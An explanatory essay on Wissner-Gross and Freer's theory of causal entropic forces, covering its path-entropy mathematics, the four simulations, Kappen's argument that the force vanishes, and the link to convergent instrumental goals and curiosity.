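# Wissner-Gross's entropy account of intelligence and the question of convergent drives such as curiosity

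## What did Wissner-Gross claim, and which questions does the claim raise?

The theory of causal entropic forces is an attempt to explain intelligent behaviour in terms of physics. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist then at Harvard and MIT, and Cameron Freer, a mathematician then at the University of Hawaii, published it in *Physical Review Letters* in April 2013. *Causal Entropic Forces*, their paper, proposed that adaptive behaviour might arise in any physical system that moves toward the states with the widest range of possible futures. Wissner-Gross has since made the bolder claim that intelligence simply is a process that tries to keep as many futures open as it can, or in his phrase to maximise "future freedom of action".

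The simplest example is a particle drifting at random in a closed box. The particle has fewer places to go next near a wall, and fewer still in a corner, while from the middle it can go anywhere. Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated such a particle and added a force that always points toward positions with more varied possible futures. The particle moved to the centre of the box and stayed near it. Real gas particles do not behave this way. The researchers imposed the force to see what would follow from it, as the science writer Philip Ball (2013) explained in a column for BBC Future.

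Their other three simulations looked more like behaviour. In one, a moving cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. In another, a disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the tube and string puzzles on tests that researchers had given to chimpanzees, crows, rooks and elephants, and they described the results as tool use and social cooperation. They had not given any of the four systems a task.

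### From a physics journal to a TED talk

Wissner-Gross and Freer drew on several fields. In cosmology, Raphael Bousso's causal entropic principle uses the entropy a universe produces as a rough measure of how many observers it contains. (Entropy is, loosely, a count of the different ways a system can be arranged; a fuller definition follows.) Cosmologists have used the principle to predict the values of cosmological parameters. In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross said he found this suggestive. If entropy production and observers are linked over the life of a universe, intelligence might come directly from entropy production over much shorter periods.

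Wissner-Gross and Freer also took a cue from the hypothesis of maximum entropy production, which researchers have applied to the development of planets and the origin of life. It holds that a system out of equilibrium moves towards states of higher entropy by the route that produces entropy fastest. Ball notes that nobody has proved this rigorously. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the general idea but changed the timescale. Their system favours whatever keeps the possible paths between now and a fixed future time most varied, rather than whatever gives the most entropy immediately.

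The third inspiration was the board game Go. By 2013, programs that sampled many possible continuations of a game had begun to beat strong human players. Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote that these programs worked by maximising the future game states they could reach. However, Wissner-Gross told io9 that the principle was to choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. These descriptions are not equivalent, because a program can count wins only if someone has already set winning as its goal.

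The pair had presented an early version, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, as a talk at a physics meeting in March 2012. They submitted the paper that May, and the journal published it on 19 April 2013. Press coverage started the same day. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and said that a company he had founded was exploring uses in robotics, economics and defence. The outside scientists Inside Science interviewed were interested and a little wary. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute called the paper provocative and "not science as usual". Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, had reservations but thought they might come down to differences of jargon. Forbes, BBC News and Physics Today covered the work within the week.

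Much of the attention went to Entropica, the software behind the simulations, and to a promotional video for it. The video shows the pole, the tube and the string, then goes well beyond the published paper, with Entropica playing Pong against itself, keeping a social network connected as friends drift apart, sending a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal, and buying low and selling high. The opening narration describes the software as earning money by trading stocks, but the stock in the demonstration is simulated and its price moves within a fixed range. Ball took Entropica to be a new start-up as well as a program. Wissner-Gross's CV lists a 2012 provisional patent application for a "causal entropy engine", but no company called Entropica.

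Ball had defended the paper when the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised it in the *New Yorker*. By May 2013, in *Stuck in the middle again*, he thought the video was over the top and could see why the critics had reacted as they did, though he still found the paper interesting and soberly presented.

Wissner-Gross presented the broader version of his claim to a general audience in November 2013, in a TEDx talk titled *An equation for intelligence*. TED's editors later featured it on TED's site as *A new equation for intelligence*. In the talk he compared his formula to E = mc² and stated that intelligence is a force that acts to maximise future freedom of action. He repeated the idea in two short essays, both available on Edge and published in books in 2015. In *Intelligence As a Property*, he described upright walking, tool use and cooperation as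 side effects of a deeper process that maximises freedom. In *Engines Of Freedom*, he predicted that intelligent machines will think about how to make themselves freer. According to a review in Technology and Society, the futurist Richard Yonck later considered several definitions of intelligence in his book *Future Minds* and settled on Wissner-Gross's.

### Entropy, paths and agents

Popular accounts often describe entropy as disorder, which makes the theory sound perverse, as if clever things were the ones that make a mess. It helps more to think of entropy as a measure of spread over possibilities. Suppose that a situation can turn out in several ways, each with its own probability p. The entropy is

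S = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.17 nats, because there is little doubt about what will happen, and if one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

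Physicists use the same sum, multiplied by a constant, for the entropy of a gas, and engineers use it without the constant to measure information. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, argues that the shared formula is at most a first hint of a connection between information and heat, and that no foundational connection exists. A quantity can have the mathematical form of an entropy without obeying the second law of thermodynamics, the law that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease.

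Wissner-Gross and Freer measure spread over whole *paths*, where a path is everything the system does between now and some later time. For example, suppose a counter on a row of five squares takes two steps, each left or right with equal probability, except that at either end it has to step back inward. From the middle square it has four equally likely paths (left-left, left-right, right-left, right-right), so the entropy over paths is 1.39 nats. From an end square the first step is forced, which leaves two equally likely paths and an entropy of 0.69 nats. From each of the other two squares the entropy is 1.04 nats, so entropy is highest in the middle of the row and falls toward the ends.

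The *causal path entropy* is the entropy over all paths from the present state. A *causal entropic force* is a push toward states where this entropy is higher. Both depend on the *horizon*, written τ (tau), which is how far ahead the paths run. With a horizon of one step, the three inner squares all have the same entropy, 0.69 nats, so the counter isn't pushed toward the centre.

In the study of decision-making, an *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to select an action based on what it has observed so far. A *reward* is a number attached to what happens, and designers of learning systems typically adjust the policy to make the total reward over time as high as they can. A *final goal* is something the agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps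 with a final goal. For a person who buys a train ticket to see the sea, seeing the sea is the final goal and buying the ticket is an instrumental one.

### Three claims about options

Three different claims travel under the heading of intelligence and open futures, and each would need its own kind of evidence.

Wissner-Gross's boldest claim, made in the TEDx talk and the essays, is that intelligence *is* option-keeping. No experiment can refute a definition outright, but a definition can fit its subject badly. For this one to fit, intelligence and option-keeping would have to rise and fall together, even in awkward cases. A chess player who forces checkmate ends the game and leaves no further moves. People take vows and sign contracts specifically to give up options. Conversely, a very simple mechanism might keep its options open without doing anything most people would call clever.

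Wissner-Gross and Freer were more careful in the journal paper, where they wrote that causal entropic forces *can cause* sophisticated behaviour in simple systems, and that this suggests a "potentially general" model. This means that keeping options open is sufficient to produce intelligent behaviour, whatever intelligence itself may be. Wissner-Gross stretched this claim when he told io9 that trying to take control of the world may come before intelligence and give rise to it. Simulations are the right sort of evidence for the sufficiency claim, provided that they include tasks chosen by other people and that the experimenters can separate the force's effect from that of the simulator, which already contains an accurate model of what will happen next.

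Wissner-Gross and Freer also extend the sufficiency claim to biology. They suggest that a living agent could estimate the force by imagining many possible futures, and that doing so might help it survive. Ball pointed out that some of Wissner-Gross's comments could mean either that real animals work this way or only that a simple model produces behaviour resembling theirs. To show that animals do work this way, researchers would have to find situations in which keeping options open conflicts with another goal, such as getting food, and then observe what the animals do.

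The third, instrumental claim is that intelligent agents keep options open because options help them get other things. Money is an everyday example, since people with very different plans all find it useful. An instrumental goal is called *convergent* if it would serve a wide range of final goals. Supporting the claim would require an argument or theorem that covers many possible goals, and observations of agents with unrelated goals pursuing the same means. If the claim is true, such agents should also give up options when doing so serves their goals better than keeping them.

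Wissner-Gross treats goals as a means of keeping options open, which reverses the instrumental view. In his TEDx talk, he used the example of a tunnel to explain how an agent that only wants options could come to pursue a particular goal. A driver accepts a narrow path for a while because many destinations lie beyond it, and an investor ties up money now to have more later. On his view, a chess player tries to win because of what winning makes possible outside the game, while on the instrumental view the player keeps pieces mobile in order to win. The two players might make the same moves through most of a game, but they would choose differently when a single irreversible act would achieve the goal and close off everything else.

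The identity claim and the instrumental claim are also in tension. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental claim is most interesting if he is right, because it then identifies something that agents with very different goals would have in common. But if the identity claim is right, and intelligence is itself a drive toward open futures, then every intelligent agent would share that motive from the start, and goals could not vary as freely as Bostrom supposes. The disc that frees another disc from a tube is evidence for the sufficiency claim, but it has no bearing on what an agent with its own goal would do.

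### Seeking information and being curious

Causal path entropy does not measure learning. The particle in the box learns nothing by moving to the middle. But an agent that estimates its possible futures needs a model of its world, and with a poor model it will misjudge which states keep the most futures open. Such an agent therefore has a reason to seek knowledge because it is useful. Whether it would also value knowledge for its own sake is a separate question, and people tend to call both motives "curiosity".

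*Information-seeking* is behaviour in which an agent investigates what it does not know, for whatever reason. A *curiosity drive* is a motive that makes learning or novelty rewarding in itself. Suppose an agent wants only money and is allowed to open one of two closed doors, one of which has $100 behind it. If it guesses, it can expect $50. If it can look through the keyholes first, it gets the full $100. The look is worth the $50 difference, which is called the *value of information*. If both doors have $100 behind them, the look is worth nothing and the agent will not pay for it, but an agent with a curiosity drive might still want to look.

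One way to tell whether an agent seeks information as a means or as a final goal is to remove every use for the information and see whether the agent keeps looking. This test is hard to apply because an agent that cannot tell in advance which facts will matter has a reason to investigate some things that seem useless, and an observer could easily mistake that for curiosity. The origin of a motive can also mislead. Natural selection may have given animals a curiosity drive because knowledge helped their ancestors survive, and a programmer may build one into a machine because it speeds up training. The drive would then exist because learning was useful, but learning would still be a final goal for the animal or the machine.

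## How does a causal entropic force work?

Wissner-Gross and Freer built their force by altering a familiar one, the kind that makes a stretched rubber band pull back. Science News' *A New View of Gravity* attributes that pull purely to probability, because the pieces of the long molecules inside the rubber have many more possible arrangements when the band is loose than when it is taut. A toy molecule with four links, each pointing left or right, has only one arrangement that stretches it fully to the right, but six (two links left, two right) that bring its ends together. If heat keeps flipping the links at random, the chain spends much more time bunched up than stretched, and anyone who holds it out feels a tug even though the links don't attract each other.

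Physicists call this an *entropic force* and write it as

F = T ∇S

Here T is the temperature and S is the entropy. The symbol ∇ (read "grad", for gradient) stands for how steeply the entropy rises and in which direction. The force points toward higher entropy and is stronger at higher temperatures.

Applying the formula requires deciding which arrangements of the links to count. Each exact arrangement is a *microstate*, and all the arrangements that share a measured property, such as the length of the chain, make up a *macrostate*. When the microstates are equally likely, the entropy of a macrostate is k_B times the natural logarithm of the number of microstates in it, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a pure number into energy per degree of temperature.

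Wissner-Gross and Freer took this formalism from Verlinde's *On the origin of gravity and the laws of Newton* (2011), which argues that gravity is an entropic force. Their theory doesn't depend on that claim, since polymers show entropic forces whether or not gravity is one.

### From arrangements to paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the equation and changed what goes into the count. In their version a microstate is a whole path up to the horizon τ. A macrostate is the set of all paths that begin in the same place. Every path has exactly one beginning, so each macrostate corresponds to exactly one present state, and its entropy becomes a property of where the system is now. This is the causal path entropy:

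S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

The formula is ordinary entropy, −Σ p ln p, with paths in place of outcomes. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t), given that it starts at x(0). Continuous paths are too numerous to list, so an integral over paths, written with Dx(t), replaces the sum. Pr includes every way the surroundings could produce the path during the same interval.

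When there are only a few possible states, the entropy can be calculated without an integral. In *Resilience as pathway diversity*, Lade, Walker and Haider (2019) calculated it for a model of poverty with three states: not poor, at risk, and trapped. They listed every path of ten transitions and its probability. The entropy was highest for the not-poor state and lowest for the trapped state, from which few paths lead out. They used the entropy only to describe how many futures someone has, and their calculation does not imply that a household will drift toward the state with more futures.

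The drift comes in with a separate assumption, the causal entropic force:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀

Other physicists had worked with entropies over paths, but they typically grouped the paths by quantities such as an average over the whole path. The slope of such an entropy can describe how a system behaves overall, but it does not specify the force on a particular particle at a particular moment. Grouping paths by their starting point solves this, because the slope then measures how the entropy changes with the particle's current position.

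The algebra also had a precedent in work on elastic materials. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, compared the equations with very similar ones published under the same name in 2004. The 2004 equations sum over the states of a system, but Wissner-Gross and Freer added the step to future paths.

### A corridor of five cells

A corridor of five cells can illustrate the whole construction. It is like the earlier row of squares, except that the counter may also stay where it is. The counter has three possible moves at each step, so there are nine possible two-step paths. Only paths that stay inside the corridor count, and these are treated as equally likely. An end cell, such as the left one, has five: stay-stay, stay-right, right-left, right-stay and right-right. The next cell has eight, because only left-left leaves the corridor, and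 the middle cell has all nine.

The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, in nats, with k_B set to 1. The other half of the corridor mirrors this one.

| Starting cell | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 2 paths, 0.69 | 5 paths, 1.61 | 13 paths, 2.56 |
| Next to the end | 3 paths, 1.10 | 8 paths, 2.08 | 22 paths, 3.09 |
| Middle | 3 paths, 1.10 | 9 paths, 2.20 | 25 paths, 3.22 |

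With a horizon of two steps, the entropy rises by 0.47 from the end cell to its neighbour and by 0.12 from the neighbour to the middle cell. The force is proportional to this slope, so it pushes the counter toward the middle and is about four times stronger beside the wall than one cell further in. At the middle cell, the slopes on the two sides cancel and the force is zero.

The example treats all available future paths as equally likely, which is how Mann and Garnett (2015) read the principle in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*. On this reading, the probability of a first move is proportional to the number of paths it opens. Three of the five paths from the left end start with a move to the right, so that move is 60% likely. The 2013 formula instead uses the probabilities produced by the system's own dynamics. The choice makes little difference in this example. If the counter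 picks at random among its available moves at each step, the two-step entropies are 1.59, 2.06 and 2.20.

Discarding paths matters far more because it produces the entire slope in entropy. In the published simulations, objects bounce off the walls. Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that bouncing, unlike absorption, leaves the entropy the same everywhere and so produces no force.

### Strength, horizon and the cases with no force

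Wissner-Gross and Freer call T_c the *causal path temperature*. It sets the strength of the force, so doubling T_c doubles the force at every point. In a system with other forces, such as gravity or friction, T_c determines how strong the pull toward open futures is relative to them.

The horizon τ determines which differences between places affect the force. In a corridor of 101 cells with a two-step horizon, the 97 cells in the middle all have nine paths each, so no force acts on a counter in any of them. With a longer horizon, the walls affect cells further inward.

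According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, T_c and τ are the only free parameters, though the force also depends on the dynamics of the system, which determine what paths exist and how probable they are. They list three cases in which it vanishes:

- The dynamics are the same everywhere, which physicists call *translational symmetry*. In an endless corridor every cell has nine two-step paths. The entropy is as high as it can be, but it has no slope.
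- The horizon shrinks to zero. No path has time to differ from any other.
- The system and its environment are both deterministic. Each starting point then leads to a single path with a probability of 1, so the entropy is zero everywhere.

As the third case shows, the entropy measures only variety that comes from randomness, so it is not a measure of freedom. A deterministic machine with a hundred buttons gives its operator plenty of choice, but if the operator is also deterministic and counts as part of the system, the formula gives zero. The formula also does not distinguish noise that affects a system from actions that an agent controls.

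Wissner-Gross and Freer found non-trivial behaviour in their four simulated systems when two conditions held. First, the characteristic energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, had to exceed the characteristic energy of the system's own motion. For the cart and pole, this is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole, so a force that is too weak cannot overcome gravity. Second, the horizon had to be longer than the system's own timescale, which for the pole is the time it takes to swing through half a circle under gravity. If the horizon is too short, the possible paths from a hanging pole end before the pole has moved far, so the entropy reflects little of what the pole could do.

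The first condition also shows how far T_c is from a temperature in the usual sense. Lifting a 100-gram weight on a half-metre pole from the bottom of its swing to the top takes about one joule. For k_B T_c to exceed that, T_c has to be above 7 × 10²² kelvin, while the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million kelvin. A rubber band pulls noticeably at room temperature because a huge number of molecules pull together. The simulation has only a single pole, so whoever runs it has to set T_c to a value that no heat source could supply.

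### Averaging the first kicks

The slope of an integral over all possible paths is awkward to calculate, so Wissner-Gross and Freer derived a more usable form for objects that obey ordinary mechanics inside a bounded region. They attached the parts to be forced (the cart, for example) to a heat bath at temperature T_r, which gives each part a random kick at short, regular intervals. The kicks follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the motion between kicks is deterministic.

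The derivation then takes three steps. The first is to move the derivative inside the integral, so that the question becomes how the probability of each path changes when the starting point shifts slightly. The second is to write the probability of a path as a product, one factor for each interval between kicks:

Pr(path) = Pr(first interval) × Pr(second interval) × …

With the later points of the path held fixed, only the first factor depends on the starting point. The third step uses a property of bell curves: the derivative of a bell curve is the same curve multiplied by the distance from its centre. Here that distance is proportional to the first kick, f(0), so the derivative of the path's probability is 2f(0)/(k_B T_r) times the probability itself. Substituting this into the formula for the force gives

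F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c / T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

where j labels the coordinate being pushed, such as the position of the cart.

Each possible future path begins with a kick in some direction, f_j(0). The formula multiplies this kick by −Pr ln Pr, the amount that the path contributes to the entropy, and adds up the results for all the paths. Kicks to the left and right cancel if they lead to equally varied futures. If the futures that begin with a kick to the right are more varied, the total points right.

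The corridor behaves the same way. Of the five paths from the left end, three start by moving right and two by staying put, so the average first move is 0.6 of a cell to the right. From the second cell, three paths start by moving right, three by staying put and two by moving left, for an average of 0.125 of a cell to the right. From the middle, the average is zero. The push again points inward and weakens toward the middle. The numbers differ from the entropy slopes because the derivation assumes small random kicks that follow a bell curve, while the counter moves in whole cells.

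Although the force acts only on the chosen coordinates, the path probabilities cover every part of the system. In the cart and pole simulation, the force acts only on the cart, but the variety of the pole's possible motions also counts toward the entropy. The formula can therefore favour pushing the cart in ways that change what the pole can do.

### Estimating the force from imagined futures

Listing every path works for two steps in a corridor, but at twenty steps a counter away from the walls has about 3.5 billion paths, and a swinging pole has infinitely many. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent imagine many futures, which amounts to Monte Carlo sampling. The agent draws a random sample of paths from a learned model of its world and estimates the force from that sample. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, describes the result as a kind of navigation in which the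 agent estimates the causal path entropy at its location and follows its slope.

A working version appears in simulations by Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*. Each of their agents is a disc on a plane, surrounded by other discs. To decide how to move, it treats everything else as frozen and generates a number of imaginary random walks from its current position. For each walk it records the first kick and the amount of room that the walk covered, measured by how far the points of the walk lie from their average position. A walk that runs into a neighbour folds back on itself and covers less room. The estimated force is

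F ≈ (2θ / TN) Σ fₙ ln(Ωₙ / ⟨Ω⟩)

where θ plays the part of T_c, T is the temperature of the imagined kicks, N is the number of walks, fₙ is the first kick of walk n, Ωₙ is the room it covered and ⟨Ω⟩ is the average over all the walks. The logarithm is positive for a walk that covered more room than average and negative for a cramped one. Suppose that there are only two walks, with equal and opposite first kicks. The walk to the right covers 1.5 times the average room and the walk to the left covers half of it. The first contributes 0.41 of a kick to the right. The second contributes −0.69 of a kick to the left, which is also a push to the right. The agent moves a little way in that direction, discards the walks and starts again.

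Hornischer and colleagues had to approximate path entropy. They assumed that the probability of a sampled path is inversely proportional to the space it covers, so their agents in effect seek places from which random walks spread out widely. The approximation is sensible, but a simulation that uses it does not test the exact formula.

They also found that looking further ahead changes how a crowd of such agents behaves. When the imagined walks ended, on average, less than one disc diameter from their start, 800 agents scattered at random. At about three diameters the agents formed short chains, at between five and six the chains grew into a labyrinth, and at about ten they closed into honeycomb-like cells. Such patterns don't prove that agents look ahead, though. Andrecut simulated agents that wander at random and stop while they are touching at least two others, and they also formed long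 chains.

Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, did without the slope. Each agent in their simulated flock has five possible actions: carry on, speed up, slow down, turn left or turn right. It builds a tree of futures four steps deep, with up to 625 sequences of actions, assuming that all the others will fly straight on. At each point in the tree it predicts its view of the flock as a ring of 40 sensors, each light or dark, and cuts off any branch that would end in a collision. It then takes whichever of the five immediate actions leads to the highest entropy of predicted views. The horizon works as it does in the original theory, but the entropy is over what the agent would see, and the futures differ because of the agent's own possible actions instead of random kicks.

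Turley and Turner also gave some agents a preferred direction of travel. These agents choose the action with the highest total of two scores, one for entropy and one for alignment with that direction. When the preference was weak, the flock of 50 held together. As it grew stronger, the agents that had it broke away, sometimes alone and sometimes with part of the flock. Raising the weight on the preference is like lowering T_c in the original formula, because the agent will give up more future variety to travel in its preferred direction.

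### Why the force has to be imposed

Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) reported that Wissner-Gross and Freer had proposed the existence of a force that maximises causal path entropy. Their paper is more guarded than this wording, which readers could easily take to mean that they had found a new force of nature. It states that such a force can always be defined, and that it "can be treated as a real microscopic force". In the simulations, the researchers calculated the force and applied it to the parts they had chosen. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, fairly captioned a picture of the balanced pole as the work of "a modified version of thermodynamics".

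A rubber band has a physical mechanism that a causal entropic force lacks. Its molecules keep moving from one arrangement to another, and this movement produces the pull without anyone having to count the arrangements. But a system takes only one of its possible future paths, and the others cannot push it toward places where more paths begin, because they never happen. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest interpreting T_c as the rate at which paths turn into one another in an ensemble of all possible paths. This would restore the parallel, but they describe that ensemble as hypothetical.

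Hornischer and colleagues make a similar distinction. They note that if their agents' random walks were real chains that could not cross, an ordinary entropic force would make the agents repel one another, much as star-shaped polymer molecules do. The walks are imaginary, however, and affect the agents only because the program calculates a force from them and moves the agents accordingly.

Wissner-Gross and Freer point out that without the force, the average position of a particle diffusing in a box would drift to the centre, because the particle would become equally likely to be anywhere, but its most likely position would stay where it started. Holding the particle near the centre takes an additional push, and swinging up a pole also takes energy. A simulation can supply the push and the energy without a physical source, but a robot would need a computer to estimate the force and a motor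 to deliver it, and an animal would need a brain and muscles.

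## What did the simulations show, and does the mathematics explain them?

Wissner-Gross and Freer supported their theory with four computer simulations. They used two, the particle in a box and the cart and pole, as illustrations. The other two, the tool and cooperation puzzles, matter more to their argument because tool use and cooperation are part of what evolutionary theorists call the human "cognitive niche", a set of mental abilities that let people adapt to competition faster than they could through natural selection.

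### The four systems

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to the particle in both dimensions of its flat box, and it moved to the centre.

In the second system, the cart swings the hanging pole up and keeps it upright. Researchers often use this balancing task as a simple model of walking on two legs, and Wissner-Gross and Freer thought the upright pole's small movements resembled the sway of a person standing still. They argued that once the pole is up, the cart can send it to any other angle with little energy, so more paths are open. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its angular momentum would vary less. Earlier work had shown that random jitter can help stabilise an upright pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer saw their advance as showing that noise can also swing a hanging pole up, even when the noise is only a future possibility.

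In the tool puzzle, the force acts only on the large disc. That disc knocked the loose small disc into the tube, freed the one inside, and then kept pushing the freed disc around. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared this pushing to play.

In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a lightweight "handle" disc. A string joins the handles and runs around a horizontal bar that can move up and down. The bar carries a target disc that neither of the first two discs can reach. These two discs first lined up and then pushed the handles down together, which brought the target within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to each disc independently and added no rule for coordinating them.

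As far as they knew, no simple physical process had completed such animal tests before. A supplement gives further details of the systems and the control experiments, and the paper itself does not report how often each system succeeded.

### Discs and labels

One objection is that the simulations contain only discs, and "animal", "tool" and "food" are just labels. A programmer could run almost any simulation, see where the discs end up, and then think of a creature that would have wanted them there. A program that maximises some quantity will also solve some problems by luck, so if a person picks both the quantity and the problem, much of the intelligence may lie in that person's choices.

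The objection is only partly fair. Wissner-Gross and Freer took the layout of both puzzles from published animal experiments, so they did not invent the story afterwards. But they made many of the choices that determined what would happen. They made the tube too narrow for the large disc and wide enough for the small one. They set the masses and drag in the cooperation puzzle so that pulling together moved the target much more strongly than pulling alone or out of time. They also staggered the starting positions of the two discs, which made the task harder because a disc that began pushing at the wrong moment would pull the string out of reach.

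The force also happens to favour success in both puzzles, because success frees an object, and that raises path entropy almost by definition. Suppose the large disc has nine equally likely paths while the other disc is stuck. If the stuck disc comes free and can then go any of three ways, independently of the large one, there are 27 combined paths, and the entropy rises by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A crow that gets meat out of a tube eats it, which leaves one fewer object to move around, whereas the force would favour leaving the meat uneaten. A puzzle in which the prize disappears when it is reached would therefore better test whether the force can do what the crow does.

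The software pursues the same objective in all four systems, higher path entropy, and only the surroundings differ, although Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that it "self-determines what its own objective is". To show that path entropy in particular matters, the researchers would have to compare it with other quantities on the same puzzles. For example, a force that increased the total distance travelled by all the discs might also free the one in the tube.

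### Kappen's argument that the force is zero

Hilbert Kappen, a physicist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, made the more basic objection that the causal path entropy in these systems is the same wherever they start. If so, the entropy has no slope, and the force that supposedly solved the puzzles is zero.

The argument covers any system whose next state is its present state plus two terms:

x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t)) + noise

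The term f, the *drift*, includes everything predictable, such as gravity, friction and the pull of a string. The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero. Kappen notes that all classical mechanical systems with added noise fit this description, including the four in the paper.

The next state depends only on the present one, so the system has no memory of how it got there. Mathematicians call this a *first-order Markov process*. Its path entropy is a sum with one term for each step:

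S(x₀) = s(x₀) + ⟨s(x₁)⟩ + ⟨s(x₂)⟩ + …

Here s(x) is the uncertainty about the next step for a system at x, and the angle brackets mean an average over the places where the system might be by then.

The next part of the argument is the entropy of a single step. For one coordinate with noise of variance ν, it is

s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

The drift does not appear in this formula because it shifts the bell curve without changing its width, and the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width.

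If the noise has the same variance everywhere, every term in the sum is the same constant, and averaging over places doesn't change it. The total then depends on the number of steps and the size of the noise, but not on x₀. Kappen adds that this holds however short the time steps are, so coarse time steps can't explain the result.

A counter on an endless row of cells shows the same thing with whole numbers. With three equally likely kicks per step (left, right or none), it has nine two-step paths from every cell, so the entropy is always ln 9, or 2.20 nats. If a drift carries the counter back to its starting cell before each kick, it can never get more than one cell away, but it still has three possible positions after each step. It therefore still has nine paths and an entropy of ln 9. The counter has the same path entropy with or without the drift, although most people would say that it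 has more open futures when it moves freely.

The pole is a similar case. The random kicks act only on the cart, and the rest of the motion follows by ordinary mechanics. Whether the pole starts up or down, each series of kicks produces one motion of the cart and pole, and the kicks are equally varied. An upright pole may well have more futures in an everyday sense, but the path entropy is the same for both starting positions.

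*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) independently reaches the same conclusion. It derives the entropy of paths for systems with constant noise and concludes that the size of the random fluctuations determines this entropy, because the fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty once the starting state is known.

Another critic, Enrique Canessa of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, claimed priority because the similar equations from 2004 were his. He did not dispute the simulations. Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply to either comment.

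### Walls, hidden variables and a missing reference

Kappen considered several ways in which the entropy might still depend on the starting point. The most promising is the effect of walls. The table below gives the path entropy two steps ahead, in nats, for a counter with three equally likely kicks in the earlier corridor of five cells.

| What happens at a wall | End cell | Next to the end | Middle cell |
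|---|---|---|---|
| Paths that would leave don't count, and the rest are equally likely | 1.61 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| The wall absorbs the counter, and only the surviving paths add to the entropy | 1.22 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| The counter bounces, and a path records only which cells it is in | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| The counter bounces, and a path records both cell and velocity | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Only the last version has no slope. When the counter bounces, a kick toward the wall puts it back in the end cell, where it would also be with no kick. If the path records only cells, these two outcomes become one and the entropy falls. Also recording velocity keeps them separate, because the counter is moving away from the wall after a bounce and is at rest if there was no kick.

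Only the last row matches the theory as Wissner-Gross and Freer defined it. Their paths run through both positions and momenta, and Kappen notes that they explicitly describe the collisions with the walls as elastic, which means that objects bounce off without losing energy. Their derivation also assigns zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region, but this is compatible with both the top row and the last row, because a bouncing particle also stays inside the region.

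Absorbing walls would restore the force, but as Kappen says, the behaviour would then result entirely from how the system interacts with its walls. The pole would stand up only if doing so changed how often the system hit a boundary. This is very different from the explanation that the pole stands up because it can reach more angles from an upright position.

Kappen's sum also fails if there are hidden variables, meaning that the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next. The recorded path is then no longer a first-order Markov process, and its entropy can vary from place to place. In the third row of the table, for example, the record omits the velocity. Kappen thought that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole. He added that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention in the paper that anything has to be hidden.

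The remaining possibility is to treat time as continuous. As the steps get shorter, the noise in each one shrinks, its entropy falls without limit, and the sum over all the steps has no finite value. The usual remedy is *relative entropy*, which measures how much the paths of a system differ from those of a reference process with the same noise and a different drift. If the system has drift f and the reference has drift g, Kappen's formula for one coordinate is

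K(x₀) = ½ ⟨∫ (f − g)² / ν dt⟩

This quantity does depend on the starting point, so its slope could supply a force, but the direction of that force depends on g. Suppose a particle has no drift of its own and the force pushes it toward paths that resemble the reference more closely. The force will point to the centre of the box if the reference drift pulls toward the centre and vanishes there, but to the left wall if the reference drift pulls that way. Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify a reference process, so Kappen calls their account incomplete in continuous time.

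### What the programs may have measured

Kappen's argument is about the formula, so the animations could still be genuine. A program has to estimate path entropy from a limited sample of simulated paths, and the estimate may have a slope where the exact quantity has none.

This could easily happen if the program measured where the imagined paths end. In the corridor with bouncing walls, the entropy of the counter's final cell after two steps is 0.94 nats from the end cell, 1.31 from the next and 1.52 from the middle. The entropy rises toward the middle even though the counter bounces, because walks that start near a wall end crowded together. On the endless row, the same measure distinguishes the free counter (1.52) from the tethered one (1.10).

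An undated personal web page, *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, describes a working program of this kind. The program tries a set of possible actions, follows each with random actions for a fixed number of steps, and estimates how densely the final states are packed. It then moves away from the actions that lead to densely packed states. With this rule, the particle goes to the centre of the box and stays near it.

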